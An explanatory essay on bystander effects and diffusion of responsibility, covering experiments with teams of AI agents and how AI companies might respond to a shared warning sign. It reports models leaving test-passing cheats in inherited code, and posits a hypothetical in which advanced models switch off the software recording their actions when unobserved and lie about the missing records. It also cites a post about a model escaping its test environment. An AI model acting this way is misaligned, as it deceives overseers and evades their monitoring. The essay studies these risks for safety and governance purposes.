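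The researchers compared the safety scores of 1,054 runs, adjusting for one behavior after another, to see how much of the gap these behaviors could explain.

| Adjusting for | Single agent's lead over the team |
|---|---|
| Model only | 24.1 points |
| Model and testing | 18.4 points |
| Model, testing and discovery | 16.8 points |
| Model, testing, discovery and repair | 3.9 points |

Among runs that were alike in whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to repair it, teams did almost as well as single agents. The single agents' lead shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, a drop of 84 percent, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

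In the last row, the runs without a repair include all those in which nobody looked, because by definition an agent had to discover harm before attempting a repair. Across the five models, the ordinary teams discovered harm in only about 27 percent of runs, so the large drop doesn't show that the agents mostly saw the harm and ignored it.

The 84 percent is also not a causal estimate, as the researchers acknowledge. They assigned the arrangements at random, so working as a team did lower the safety scores. But they didn't assign whether agents tested and repaired the program; they only observed it. An agent with the whole problem in front of it may be more likely both to test the program and to write a cautious one, and some of the benefit attributed to testing would then come from caution. The annotating model could also have made errors, particularly because it was given each run's final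 score before the transcripts. The requirement for quotations limits that bias but doesn't remove it.

### Reviewers and a safety lead

The researchers tried several ways of adding review, but none reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. They gave each coder its own reviewer, had the coders review one another, and had the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

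A group chat recovered 54 of the 59 points with Mythos Preview but none with Opus 4.6. Sending every safety concern to the manager for a decision did not close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

Results were better when the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for making sure the finished system met the safety goal and free to change any file to do so. Averaged over the five models, this raised the safety score by 26 points, though the benefit was uneven. The only arrangement that worked reliably on the sepsis task combined the lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Together, the lead and specification added 32 points.

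The specification and the lead seem to have helped in different ways. The specification alone added 15 points, but it did not make agents test the program or discover harm more often. The researchers infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part of the job. The lead's benefit was mostly associated with more testing and repair.

Appointing a safety lead settles who will act, as does the lobby notice that names one tenant as the caller. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by proving mathematically that two agents can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them decides alone, and that a larger group has to elect a member to make the decision. But in the theorem, diffusion means that more than one agent could have prevented an outcome. The theorem does not address whether agents become less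 likely to prevent it, so the experiment does not confirm the theorem.

### Keeping to the assigned task

An agent that writes one module and never runs the whole program may just be following instructions. Developers train these models to stick closely to what they are asked to do, which is sensible because an agent that rewrites other agents' files uninvited can cause harm. The manager had asked each coder for one module. On this view, responsibility did not diffuse among the coders, because none of them was ever responsible for the whole system.

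Obedience probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The gap remained when the researchers told every coder to fix any safety problem it saw, including problems in other coders' modules. Timing may also have contributed. The coders worked at the same time, so one that finished early may have had no complete program to test, whereas the safety lead could not finish until the system was complete.

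Going from one agent to nine simultaneously changes how many agents could act, how much of the problem each has to deal with, and what each has been asked to do. Bickman's telepathy experiment separated such influences by varying only whether the other bystander could help. An equivalent test for AI agents would give one coder the same module and instructions every time, and vary only how many other agents could run the complete program.

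The news recommender task gives the theory less support. Agents had to choose 50 articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 12 points on average, and combining the lead and the specification again worked best. But testing, discovery and repair accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Teams discovered harm in just 7 percent of runs, and never with Mythos Preview. Something other than a failure to check must explain most of the gap on this task.

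All five models came from Anthropic. Other companies' agents may behave differently, since Shen and colleagues had mixed results with OpenAI's models.

### Whether agents notice

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models from several companies on 240 team tasks. Each model worked with live AI partners and one scripted teammate that created a problem. The researchers scored a model only on tasks it could do alone when it had all the facts.

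Some of the tasks included work that the team needed but that was nobody's job. In one, a supplier emailed a purchasing team that prices would rise 9 percent on Monday. A colleague on leave had an approved order of £18,640 planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 opened the same email four times and moved up its own orders, but never opened the queue. In a hospital scheduling task, Claude Opus 5.5 did the unassigned work and GPT-6 Astra did not.

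In a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative in 92 percent of runs on quiet workdays and 72 percent on busy ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models fail because they don't notice problems, not because they notice them and leave them to others. Kimi K3.1 Pro took the initiative less often when it spent more effort on reasoning, and they reject a bystander effect as the reason.

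Their results count against the kind of bystander effect in which an agent sees the problem and waits, but they do not rule out loafing. An agent that considers a colleague's queue the colleague's responsibility will never open it, and in the transcript this looks the same as not noticing the problem. The researchers also did not vary how many teammates could have handled the problem, so they can't tell whether having teammates made the models look for problems less.

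Models failed to respond more often when they took over work from a weaker model that had cheated, for example by adding a line of code just to pass a faulty test. The leading models passed 97 percent of these tasks when they started the work themselves and 81 percent when they inherited it. They failed 56 of 165 coding handovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. Often the new model had pointed out the cheat but left it in.

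Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed helped mainly with one kind of cheat. An altered test file survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code written to fake a correct result survived in 16 of 24, down from 22. So a second checker can still leave a problem in place after being told where to look.

### Teammates who exist only in the prompt

Other studies use the term "bystander" but don't give agents any work to share. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), a model is told that several other AI systems have agreed on an answer, and then has to solve the problem itself. The other systems do not exist, and the answer is always wrong. When the model was told of two other systems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 100 percent to 43 percent on one set of problems and from 100 to 23 percent on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed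 no such drop. Models sometimes reached the right answer in their written reasoning but gave the wrong one in their final response.

This behavior is closer to conformity than to "cognitive loafing", the term Shehata and Li use for it. Someone who loafs relies on others to do the work and can do so without knowing what they think. The models in this experiment received a specific false answer and often adopted it. The result is a reason for caution about showing a second checker the first one's conclusion, but it does not show whether an agent checks less carefully because another agent is also checking.

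Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents simulated moods and personalities and ran them through classic psychology experiments, including one on learned helplessness. A close match to the human results shows that the agents can imitate people under those conditions, but it isn't evidence of how the same model would behave as one of eight coders, with a module to finish and no instruction to act like a person.

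## The argument that artificial general intelligence has no fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known use of the bystander experiments in writing about AI. It compares people who put off thinking about AI's dangers to the students who sat in the smoke. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering people who thought it was too early to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. They proposed waiting until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, was visibly close.

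### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The students in the smoke-filled room waited on one another, each hiding any alarm for fear of looking panicky.
2. A fire alarm gets people out mainly by making it acceptable to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it makes the supposed fire common knowledge, so nobody loses face by walking out.
3. No comparable signal will come before AGI exists. Impressive results will appear, like smoke, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean.
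4. People should therefore not expect a moment at which acting becomes acceptable. Those who wait for one will act too late or not at all.

Yudkowsky calls the students' behavior pluralistic ignorance, but his account relies more on evaluation apprehension. He thinks people mistake their fear of looking foolish for uncertainty about the danger. He argues that if they were really unsure whether there was a fire, they would hesitate more at an alarm than at smoke.

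His test for anyone who feels too unsure to act is to imagine that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, that everyone on Earth believes this, and that everyone agrees on what to do about it. If acting feels very different in that world, something other than uncertainty about the date is causing the hesitation. But acting could also feel easier there because it would achieve more. A researcher whose precautions work only if others take them too has a good reason to care what others believe, even if embarrassment plays no part.

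Most of the essay argues that no clear signal will come. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was half a century off, and he and his brother flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. A technology that is nearly ready can seem as far away to its inventors as one that is decades off, and people outside the leading project know even less. Work at the frontier always feels hard, yet researchers also tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard their own work feels.

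At one conference, most members of a panel of AI experts agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists offered tentative answers.

Yudkowsky also cites a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers asked about every occupation gave even odds that machines could do them all within 121 years, while those asked about every "task" gave even odds within 44 years. Yudkowsky attributes the gap to respondents' sense of which answer sounds respectable. A commenter on the essay suggested instead that the first group, having just estimated dates for individual occupations, may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than any of them. Either way, the gap shows that the forecasts depended on how the question was asked.

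These arguments are about when AGI will arrive. They do not show that people will be unable to agree that it is dangerous, and someone can support precautions without knowing the date.

### What a fire alarm does

In her reply, Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious in company, but she doubts that fire alarms work by removing that fear, partly because people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, a woman on her own got up to investigate, while participants sitting with actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then moved quickly when a fire warden did.

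The first film is weaker evidence than it looks, because the actors were told to sit still. It shows that people can ignore an alarm when those around them fake calm. Grace agreed in the comments on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong copy of her essay, that the difference between actors and real companions is very important. The psychologist who ran the experiment recalled that groups of real participants were also slower to respond than people alone, but his team never wrote up the results. Grace also collected tweets about ignored alarms, and another commenter pointed out that some of those alarms may have been drills.

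Her logical objection is stronger. Common knowledge is fragile, and if people sometimes sit through alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that everyone considers leaving acceptable.

Grace thinks alarms do several other things. They wake people up and alert those in other parts of the building, which she suspects is a large part of their value. They also give a nervous person a reason to cite for leaving besides her own sense of smell. In schools and dormitories, they signal that an authority wants everyone out, and that anyone who stays will have to argue with the fire brigade. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that schools drill children to respond to alarms.

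If alarms work through rules and drills, people can build them. Grace suggests choosing measurable thresholds for AI and the precautions that should follow in advance, and giving someone inside a company a fire warden's authority to stop a project. Someone who writes an evacuation rule months beforehand does not look frightened, so they have little reason to feel embarrassed. *Security Mindset Fire Alarms and Trigger Signatures* likewise acknowledges that there may be no alarm for imminent AGI and discusses which useful alarms people could build now.

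This is a good answer to the claim that people can only wait for events to produce an alarm, but it does not guarantee a good alarm. Grace concedes that an authority's alarm may not track the danger any better than ordinary people's judgment does. A company could also dispute whether its model had crossed a threshold, and the threshold would then be as open to dispute as smoke is as a sign of fire.

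### How far embarrassment explains inaction

Grace also questions whether the students stayed seated because they feared looking afraid. She cites the students' own explanation that the smoke was harmless, and the seizure experiment, in which people held back although nobody could see them. It is also unclear whether it was the groups who made a mistake. Three people's reactions are more evidence than one person's. And since the danger was never real, the experiment shows underreaction only if the students were properly fooled.

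Her most interesting evidence comes from introspection. She lists actions that feel hard to do around other people even though they don't reveal fear, such as wearing a cape in public or leaving a room because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling outside the window. She calls a person "groupstruck" if being observed hampers them in any way.

One explanation Grace considers is that leaving a group amounts to asking it to follow, and it is humiliating when nobody does. Suppose a student announces, "I'm going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." This should make leaving harder if he mainly fears looking scared, but easier if he mainly fears a failed bid to lead, because he has told the others they need not come. Grace's intuition is that it would be easier. This has not been tested, but an experimenter could do so in a smoky waiting room.

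She also points out that people voice fears all the time, often with little evidence. Once a worried group has formed, others can join it and gain its approval, as has happened with climate change. Embarrassment should therefore matter most for the first few people who speak up.

### Minutes, strangers and visible smoke

The smoke experiment measured whether students sitting with strangers reported visible smoke within six minutes. People thinking about AGI are in a different position, and some of the differences suggest a stronger bystander effect while others suggest a weaker one.

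They have years to read, ask questions and change their minds. That should help, but employees keep open secrets, which shows that time alone doesn't get people to speak up. Yudkowsky also observed in his institute's early fundraising that people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" when that year came.

AI researchers are also often colleagues. Among men who heard a woman fall, friends inhibited each other less than strangers did, and colleagues can discuss their doubts informally. But a researcher who raises a false alarm keeps a reputation for it, whereas a student who did so in the experiment would never have to see the other two people in the room again.

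The biggest difference is that the students could see the smoke for themselves, while the case for worrying about AGI in 2017 rested largely on arguments about systems that nobody had built. Most people could not evaluate those arguments alone, so it was sensible for them to worry less if experts were calm, unless the experts were hiding their worry or copying one another. The experiment is therefore better evidence that calm can spread through a group than that the calm about AGI was mistaken.

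### Signals short of an alarm

Grace is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm. She mainly argues that hardly any danger has one, and that people respond anyway. They mention a worry lightly, see how others react, and push a little further if it goes well. She suggests that concern about the ozone layer grew this way. A few people worried and investigated, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them. Several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

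The process can also reduce alarm. Grace describes standing in a square abroad with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about bombs, answered each other's jokes with more jokes, and changed the subject. She stayed worried and looked up the noise on her phone.

In a simple model, a small change in one person's willingness to speak can determine whether everyone in a group speaks or almost no one does. Suppose ten researchers share a worry. One will voice it regardless, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. Now suppose the second researcher waits for two people instead of one. The first speaks and nobody follows, although nine of the ten are as willing as before. An outside observer would hear from only one researcher and might conclude that hardly anyone was worried.

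In this model, one more person voicing concern is enough to restart the process, even if it isn't common knowledge that concern is acceptable. Grace's partial signals could have this effect. For example, a respected scientist could speak first, or a nervous person could cite a survey. Grace also recommends smaller groups. If a hundred groups of five hear an alarm separately, some will probably leave, and the others may see them go.

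A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* accepted that alarms are rare but argued that their rarity is the problem, citing COVID-19, Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. These cases show that gradual escalation often fails or comes too late. It is less clear that they happened because worry was socially unacceptable. For example, engineers argued against the *Challenger* launch the night before, but managers overruled them.

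Rohin Shah, who summarized Grace's essay for the Alignment Newsletter, saw much of his own work as the incremental kind she describes, which produces better evidence and tailors arguments to particular audiences.

Grace and Yudkowsky disagree more about why to act than about what to do. Grace thinks a person whose best judgment was to do nothing about AGI should not start acting merely because no alarm is coming. Such a person should ask whether the people around them have made them too relaxed, and correct for that. Yudkowsky also has an argument that does not depend on the smoke experiment. Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. If useful work on alignment is already possible, the lack of an alarm hardly matters.

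### What researchers think their colleagues believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) tested for pluralistic ignorance among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, much as Prentice and Miller had at Princeton. In May and June 2022, 327 recently published researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted how many of their peers would agree.

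| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
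| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

Respondents' average prediction of their colleagues' views on the plausibility of catastrophe was almost exactly right. The survey could detect a misperception, since respondents overestimated support for scaling by 30 percentage points. So people in this group, at that time, did not generally have the false impression that their colleagues were unworried.

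The averages hide individual errors. In their preprint, Michael and colleagues (2022) report that when respondents were grouped by confidence, even the most accurate group missed by 18.5 points on average across the survey. Many may therefore have underestimated their colleagues' concern while others overestimated it. Michael and colleagues also warn that unsure respondents may drift toward 50 percent, which would raise a low prediction. The effect here is probably small. If a fifth of respondents had picked the middle option, the rest would have averaged about 34 percent.

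The sample was about 5 percent of those eligible, and Americans were overrepresented. It did not include government officials, who may misjudge one another more. The questions were about what is plausible, and a person can think a catastrophe plausible without being worried enough to act.

The result is evidence against pluralistic ignorance but not against evaluation apprehension. A researcher who thought catastrophe plausible in 2022 could have correctly expected nearly two thirds of her colleagues to disagree. If she kept quiet for fear of their reaction, learning their actual views would not have led her to speak up.

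### Whether concern has become easier to voice

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep dismissing such fears until AGI was nearly complete. Concern is easier to voice once the people building the technology have voiced it. Much as Grace would predict, well-placed people went first.

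Worried researchers also have more evidence to cite now, but their colleagues can still dispute it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American society, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective.

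Yudkowsky's prediction about milestones has held up better. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on AI safety, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has passed all of these without widespread agreement that AGI was imminent.

Some people have tried to raise the alarm themselves. *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to declare that AGI might be near. Its author soon retracted the post as rash and apologized, but stood by its probabilities. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026) made such a declaration after its author had considered doing so for over three years. The reasons included an employer's instruction to stop writing code by hand, a model that its developer had partly withheld as too dangerous, and another that broke out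 of its test environment and hacked an organization. Two forum posts can't show whether expressing alarm has become more acceptable, especially when their readers already worry about AI. But the 2026 post could cite events, while writers in 2017 relied mostly on arguments.

Even a perfect alarm would help less with AI than with a fire. A person who leaves a burning building saves herself whatever the others do, so she has no reason to hope that someone else will leave in her place. A researcher who delays a project or publicly accuses an employer bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so people who hear the alarm still face a volunteer's dilemma.

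## What the findings predict when many observers see the same AI warning sign

Suppose that within one month, testers at four AI companies, two outside evaluators and one government institute find the same behavior in the most advanced models. When a model judges that nobody is watching, it switches off the software that records its actions, and it gives a false explanation when asked about the missing records. All seven teams found this in tests meant to bring out deception, and nobody has been hurt.

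The bystander argument predicts that each team will be slower to respond, or less likely to, than if it alone had found the behavior. The argument has five premises:

1. Each observer sees the sign.
2. Each knows that others see it too.
3. One response would be enough.
4. Responding costs whoever does it and benefits everyone.
5. The observers cannot see what the others are doing.

Schubert (2022), in *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, noted that people had cited the bystander effect to explain why society does not invest more in reducing AI risk, and asked how far the effect applies. The answer differs for companies, individual researchers and officials because different premises hold for each.

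### Who sees the sign

The seven teams see the behavior, but not all in the same model. A company tests its own models, and an evaluator tests the models that developers let it access. Within a company, a few researchers read the test transcripts, and everyone else hears what they contain secondhand or not at all.

Officials outside the institute would probably learn of it only if a company or the institute told them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on developers of the most capable models. Both sets of rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. The one clear exception is a clause in SB 53 about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring.

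An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that the clause covers only deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." All seven teams in the hypothetical case found the behavior in that kind of evaluation, so the companies may have no duty to report it. If it appeared in ordinary use and met the law's definition, a company would have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if someone were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

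The exception is reasonable because developers run these tests to provoke bad behavior, and having to report it every time they succeed could discourage them from testing. But the exception also lets the company decide whether to report.

The rules are weaker still in most other places. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and nineteen countries, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty in force for model providers to report serious incidents. No jurisdiction, including the EU, had a binding duty to report near misses. Each reporting duty they found covers only what one actor controls, such as a provider's own model, and no institution is responsible for comparing reports across companies. They therefore found no body designated to receive a report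 that the same failure has appeared in several models.

This gap matters because most of the evidence in the hypothetical case comes from repetition. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance beforehand that current training methods make models deceptive in this way. Suppose also that a test shows the behavior 80 percent of the time if the methods do this and 20 percent of the time if they don't. A company that knows only its own result should raise its estimate to 31 percent. Someone who knew that all four companies' tests had shown the behavior should be about 97 percent sure, if the tests' errors were independent. The right figure would be lower because companies use similar tests. Even so, a company that saw only its own result could reasonably stay calm when the four results together would alarm anyone who saw them.

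### What the observers know about one another

If each company thinks it is the only one to have found the behavior, it has nobody to leave the problem to, and the second premise fails. But companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have a way to find out whether others have found it too. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern." The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared such information, and gives model autonomy as an example of a capability of concern.

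Sharing information with each other would let the companies recognize the pattern, but it would also give each a reason to assume that another will inform the government, unless they agree on who does so. Reporting to an authority does not create this problem by itself. A presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, describes incident reporting as typically going one way, from industry to an authority. An office that receives two reports can see the pattern without either company learning about the other's report.

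The fifth premise is partly true of companies. They can see one another's product launches and public statements, but not one another's internal tests. A rival that says nothing may have found nothing, may still be investigating, or may have filed a confidential report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure of incidents, so a company waiting for someone else to report would not find out when someone had.

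Companies that see the same warning sign are in roughly the position of the students who overheard a seizure from separate rooms. Researchers on one testing team are more like the students in the smoke-filled room, since they can see whether their colleagues look worried. Researchers also have friends at other companies and may hear rumors of similar results. Those rumors are enough to make them think somebody else is dealing with the problem, but not enough for them to check whether anyone is.

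### The cost of going first

Car recalls provide some evidence on what it costs a company to be the first to announce a problem. *Hiding in the Herd* analyzed 3,117 recalls by automakers over 48 years and found that 73 percent came in clusters. Typically, a company announced a recall after 16 days without one, and 7.6 more followed over the next 34 days. The first recall in a cluster was associated with a stock market penalty up to 67 percent larger than the penalty for later ones. A company that would lose $60 million in market value by following could therefore lose about $100 million by going first. The penalty for going first was also larger when more time had passed since the last cluster.

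*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) reports the researchers' interpretation that companies delay recalls, consciously or not, to avoid going first. Clusters of recalls could also have more innocent causes, such as shared parts suppliers or one company's recall prompting others to check their own cars. Either way, these companies are not in a volunteer's dilemma, because one company's recall does not fix another's cars. They resemble people who fear embarrassment and wait for someone else to attract the attention. An AI company that has to admit that its model deceives people is in a similar position.

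Individual researchers who give a warning probably risk their reputation more than anything else. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they fear blame if nothing happens. The participants included 500 AI researchers, who were more worried about criticism for warning of an unlikely AI catastrophe than for warning of a likelier, smaller harm. People were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning and when the risk was speculative. Local policymakers showed the same concern. Most of this evidence comes from people imagining themselves in a situation, so it is better evidence of what they fear than of how often fear stops them from giving a warning.

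Officials at a government institute have less to lose from reporting, since finding such behavior is their job. But if the institute depends on companies for access to their models, officials may hesitate to embarrass those companies.

The other half of the fourth premise, that everyone shares the benefit, is not always true either. A company that discloses a problem might earn a reputation for candor, or might prompt regulation that hurts its rivals more than itself. If the company gains more than it loses by disclosing, it has no reason to wait for anyone else to act.

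### Reporting and investigating

The volunteer's dilemma applies only to responses that need just one team to act. It fits reporting fairly well, because a single report could be enough to alert a government. If the seven teams were interchangeable and the burden of reporting were a fifth of the report's benefit to each team, each would have about a 24 percent chance of reporting, and there would be a 15 percent chance that nobody did.

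Those figures are only illustrative. *Yes, I'll Do it* reports a large laboratory experiment with groups of 3 to about 100 people. Contrary to the equilibrium prediction, volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups.

The seven teams also differ in how much they stand to lose by acting. In experiments, when one player has less to lose by acting than the rest, groups tend to leave the job to that player, which here would be the government institute. This works only if the institute can act on what it finds, and Schwab and colleagues report that almost every government evaluation body in their sample was set up without the power to do so. The companies might then rely on the one observer that can do little except tell somebody else about the warning sign.

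Diffusion of responsibility can also occur among the organizations that receive a report. Noam Kolt and coauthors propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, so that others can see emerging risks. But the more organizations receive a report, the easier it is for each to assume that another will follow it up.

A second investigation, unlike a second report, is rarely wasted. If one team traces the behavior to a flaw in a common training method, the other six benefit, so each team has some reason to wait for another's findings. But the first team's conclusion could be wrong, and another team could catch the error. Each company also has to examine its own model, because rivals normally can't inspect it. Each team therefore has a reason to investigate even if it knows that others are doing so.

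### Pausing

If one company stops training more capable models and the others continue, it may lose customers and staff without making anyone much safer. A pause may therefore require several companies to take part, which can be a problem of assurance or of competition.

In an assurance problem, each company would be willing to pause if it were confident the others would. Suppose that for each of the four companies, a pause by all four is worth 3, continuing is worth 1 whatever the others do, and pausing while any rival continues is worth 0. If a company thinks each of its three rivals will independently pause with probability *q*, it expects 3*q*³ from pausing, which is better than continuing only if *q* is above about 69 percent. All four could therefore want a joint pause and still continue because each thinks each rival is only 60 percent likely to pause. A joint public commitment could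 solve this, for the same reason that a public announcement makes people more willing to cooperate when each needs the other.

Now suppose that continuing while the other three pause is worth 4, because the company would capture their customers. In this problem of competition, a company has no reason to pause even if it is certain the others will. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for continuing, would help. Companies might accept such a penalty. *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022) found that in a laboratory game about contributing to a common pool, teams voted for penalties large enough to deter free riding much more often than individuals did.

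A warning sign can even make a company speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption," in which a developer believes its rivals are less careful and concludes it must reach artificial general intelligence before they do. The more dangerous the technology looks, the stronger this reason seems to each developer. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a developer who wins by hurrying faces the same risk of losing control as anyone else. If a sign convinced companies of this, the value of continuing alone might fall from 4 to below 3, which would turn the competition problem into an assurance problem.

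Research on bystanders doesn't describe either problem. A bystander who sees somebody else help can usually stop worrying about the emergency, but a company that sees a rival pause may have a reason to pause too, or more to gain by continuing.

### Five predictions

For reporting, the bystander experiments lead to predictions that researchers could test.

The first prediction is that an ambiguous sign will draw less response than a clear one. Even a lone observer would respond less to an ambiguous sign, so the more informative prediction is that ambiguity will reduce response more when others have seen the sign too, through pluralistic ignorance and evaluation apprehension. Solomon and colleagues found this in staged emergencies. In Brink and colleagues' study of fraud, however, knowing that others were aware of the fraud made people less likely to report it only when the evidence was strong.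 Reading AI test results is more like reviewing suspicious accounts than hearing a crash in the next room, so the evidence for this prediction is mixed. Researchers could test it by sending AI engineers clear or ambiguous versions of the same test transcript, telling some that they are the only reader and others that they are one of ten, and comparing how often each group reports it.

When many observers know of a sign, each should also take longer to report it, because each can wait for someone else to act. The evidence for this in individuals is good. In Campos-Mercade's Copenhagen experiment, people in larger groups tended to put off helping. But victims in those groups did not wait longer for help, so a regulator that recorded only the first report of each problem could miss the effect. The regulator would need to know both when each company found the behavior and when the company reported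 it. The US Food and Drug Administration already collects both dates for recalls of drugs and medical devices, and the researchers who studied car recalls want automakers to provide them too.

Someone who believes they alone have seen a warning sign should act faster than someone who knows others have seen it too. In the seizure experiment and in Hussain and colleagues' experiment, people were more willing to act when they thought nobody else knew of the problem. But Caviola and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to warn the public when they would be the only one doing so, and much more willing when others already had. Both findings could hold if people feel more responsible for acting when only they know of a problem, but fear being blamed if only they speak publicly. The sole observer would then be quick to file a confidential report but slow to speak to a newspaper.

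Visible calm at one company should lower concern at the others, through pluralistic ignorance. The best evidence comes from the students who sat in the smoke with two passive confederates. It is much less certain that companies would react this way, because they have their own test results and months to study them, and they know that a rival with a product to sell has a reason to look calm. An experimenter could test this by giving safety researchers identical test results, telling half of them that another company saw the same results and released its model anyway, and asking everyone how dangerous the behavior is.

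The best-supported prediction is that reporting will rise when one person or office has the duty to report and knows where to send reports. Moriarty's requests to watch a radio and Schmolke and Utikal's command to report misconduct both made people more likely to act. Appointing a safety lead also made teams of AI agents safer on average, though not with every model. When the manager agent also wrote a safety specification, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the improvement extended to the worst tenth of runs on the medical task, which is encouraging because an average can improve while the most dangerous failures remain.

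Naming only the recipient of reports is a weaker measure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law has developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must also set up a way for the public to report incidents. But only developers have a duty to report. An outside evaluator who wanted to warn the state would know where to write, but could still reasonably think someone else should do it.

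### Twenty observers who follow one another

Suppose twenty people in the seven organizations know about the deceptive behavior, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it to the government. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If they base their decisions on one another's, so that either everyone reports it or nobody does, the chance may be only about 10 percent.

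The real chance of a report is probably somewhere in between. If people always follow their own organization, but the seven organizations decide independently and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 52 percent (1 − 0.9⁷). Telling thirty more employees of the same organizations would not change that figure, but telling one more independent organization would raise it to about 57 percent.

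Even teams that decide separately could all dismiss the deception if they used the same test and it made the behavior look like a software error.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic can also predict too much action. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. In effect, the person most in favor of acting decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more likely that person is to have badly overestimated the benefits.

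In the model, nobody is selfish or biased. Each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, meaning the action would do harm, one person has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one person thinks so, and acts, is about 50 percent with four people, 70 percent with seven and 97 percent with twenty.

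Bostrom and colleagues show that sensible people can correct for this without talking to one another. Each should imagine that everyone else has decided against acting, since her own decision matters only in that case, and ask what that implies about her estimate. If the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, someone in a group of four should act only when she estimates the value at 1 or more, rather than whenever her estimate is above 0. For an action whose true value is −1, this reduces the chance that someone acts from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The drawback is small, since an action worth +1 still happens 94 percent of the time.

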